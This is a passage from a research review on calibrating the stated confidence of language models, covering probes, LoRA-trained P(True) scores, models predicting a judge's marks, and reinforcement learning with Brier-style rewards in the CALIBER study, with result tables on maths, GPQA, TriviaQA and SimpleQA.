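A probe that read only the model's last layer and left its weights unchanged did not transfer well from multiple choice to written answers, but fine-tuning the weights with LoRA did. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that their probes transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills.

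The training probably teaches the model, in part, which questions it tends to get wrong. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options while keeping the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. The resulting scores were about as good as the probe's, but much worse than those from normal training. Normal training therefore taught the model something about judging answers as well as about hard topics. The knowledge of hard topics seems less likely to carry over, because a new task brings new topics.

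Of the tasks tested, code was the furthest from the training data. The table shows P(True) before training and the trained score on the 62 programming problems. All ECE figures were computed after temperature scaling on the original mixture.

| Model | Solved | P(True): AUROC | P(True): ECE | Trained: AUROC | Trained: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.569 | 0.410 | 0.800 | 0.464 |
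| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.662 | 0.702 | 0.851 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.471 | 0.527 | 0.702 | 0.561 |

Training raised the AUROC of all three models but improved calibration only for the base version of Mistral. The study lists a base model and its tuned version separately only in this test, which is small. By the Hanley and McNeil formula, the standard errors of the trained AUROCs are about 0.06 for Mistral 7B and 0.09 for its Instruct version. The two AUROCs differ by 0.15, or about 1.4 standard errors of the difference, so the gap could be due to chance. The figure of 0.800 for Llama 2 is based on two correct programs.

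The calibration gap between the two versions of Mistral, 0.214 against 0.561, is much too large to come from the choice of 62 problems. It suggests that the same training carries over less well to a tuned model. But it comes from one pair of models, and Kapoor and colleagues describe the Instruct version only as instruction-tuned, so we can learn little from it about preference tuning.

A researcher can avoid this problem by training a different model as the judge. After training, Mistral 7B ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B itself did. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with P(IK) and their two 12B models, A and B. Training B to predict which questions B could answer gave an AUROC of 0.872, while training A to predict this gave 0.846. Both models scored 0.863 when trained to predict which questions A could answer. A base model could therefore serve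 as the trained judge for a chat model, even a closed one, if enough of the chat model's answers are graded.

Grading is the main expense, and using a cheap grader introduces errors. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade the written answers. On five MMLU subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from those of human graders by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 points in both anatomy and elementary maths. A score trained on such labels learns to predict the grader's judgements, including the mistaken ones.

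### Training models to write a confidence figure

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B to predict the marks GPT-5.4 would give their open-ended replies, whether or not those marks were right. The model writes a reply, then its predicted marks from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training alternates between reinforcement learning and next-token training. Reinforcement learning rewards good replies and accurate predictions. Next-token training replaces the predicted marks with GPT-5.4's actual marks and trains the model only on those tokens, not on the reply.

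The study used 160 examples, repeated over 15 cycles. It measured agreement with the judge as $(1-\text{MAE}/9)^2$, where MAE is the average distance between the predicted and actual marks, so 1 is perfect. On held-out requests from the HelpSteer2 dataset, Qwen's agreement rose from 0.632 to 0.731, which means its average error fell from about 1.8 points to 1.3. A comparison method that used only reinforcement learning, with about 5,000 examples, reached 0.675.

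The improvement in agreement carried over to new requests from three other benchmarks, where it ranged from 0.04 to 0.11, and to new judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All the benchmarks consisted of open-ended requests, though, so the study didn't test a different kind of task, such as trivia or arithmetic.

Developers could also try to prevent the damage during preference tuning. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models scored the same reply higher when it stated high confidence than when it stated low confidence, whether the reply was good or bad. Ordinary PPO made the written confidence of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B less calibrated and worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Retraining the reward model to favour low confidence on bad replies reduced the harm.

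The clearest test of whether training on one subject carries to others also uses written confidence. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two Cohere models (7 and 30 billion parameters) on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Each model wrote a confidence figure before reasoning and another after answering. The reward for each figure was $1-(p-t)^2$, where $p$ is the figure and $t$ is its target. The target for the first figure was the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeeded, and the target for the second was 1 if that particular answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The expected reward is highest when $p$ equals the real chance of success, which is not true of ordinary preference rewards.

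They then tested the models on GPQA (198 very hard science questions), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (short factual questions that the models almost always got wrong). The table gives results for the confidence the model wrote after its answer. "Before" refers to a model trained only to write its answer and confidence in the required format, so it isn't a base model. The last column gives the trained model's skill score, which would be zero if the model always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence.

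| Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Maths | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 | 0.24 |
| 7B | GPQA | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 | −0.04 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.26 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 | −2.4 |
| 30B | Maths | 81.7% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 | 0.23 |
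| 30B | GPQA | 58.0% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 | 0.16 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 | 0.31 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 | −3.6 |

The maths results look slightly better than they should, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which checkpoint to keep. They made no further choices using the other three tests.

Training on maths clearly improved confidence scores on trivia, where both models ended with positive skill and the 30B model's AUROC rose by 0.26. On GPQA the 7B model's calibration improved but its ranking did not. On SimpleQA the ECE fell by more than half for both models, but their confidence remained far too high. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.05 would have produced a much lower Brier score. The models got about 80% of the maths test right, so their training probably gave them little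 practice at recognising tasks where nearly all their answers are wrong.

A model can have a low ECE on one task even when the correction won't carry over to others, as one of Finlay and colleagues' comparison methods shows. This method trained the 30B model to state its confidence only before reasoning. On maths, its ECE was 0.023, almost the best of all the methods, but its AUROC was 0.508. Its ECE was 0.190 on GPQA, 0.183 on TriviaQA and 0.756 on SimpleQA. Given the model's accuracy on each test, a constant confidence of 0.805 would have matched all four ECEs to within 0.001. The model seems to have learned its success rate on maths problems and repeated it on every test.

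Finlay and colleagues also swapped the targets, training the early confidence estimate on the single answer and the later one on the share of successful attempts. On maths, the swapped 7B model was slightly better calibrated than the original, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028. Its ECE was higher than the original's on TriviaQA (0.128 against 0.082) and SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). Choosing between the two versions by their calibration on maths alone would therefore have favoured the one that carried over worse.
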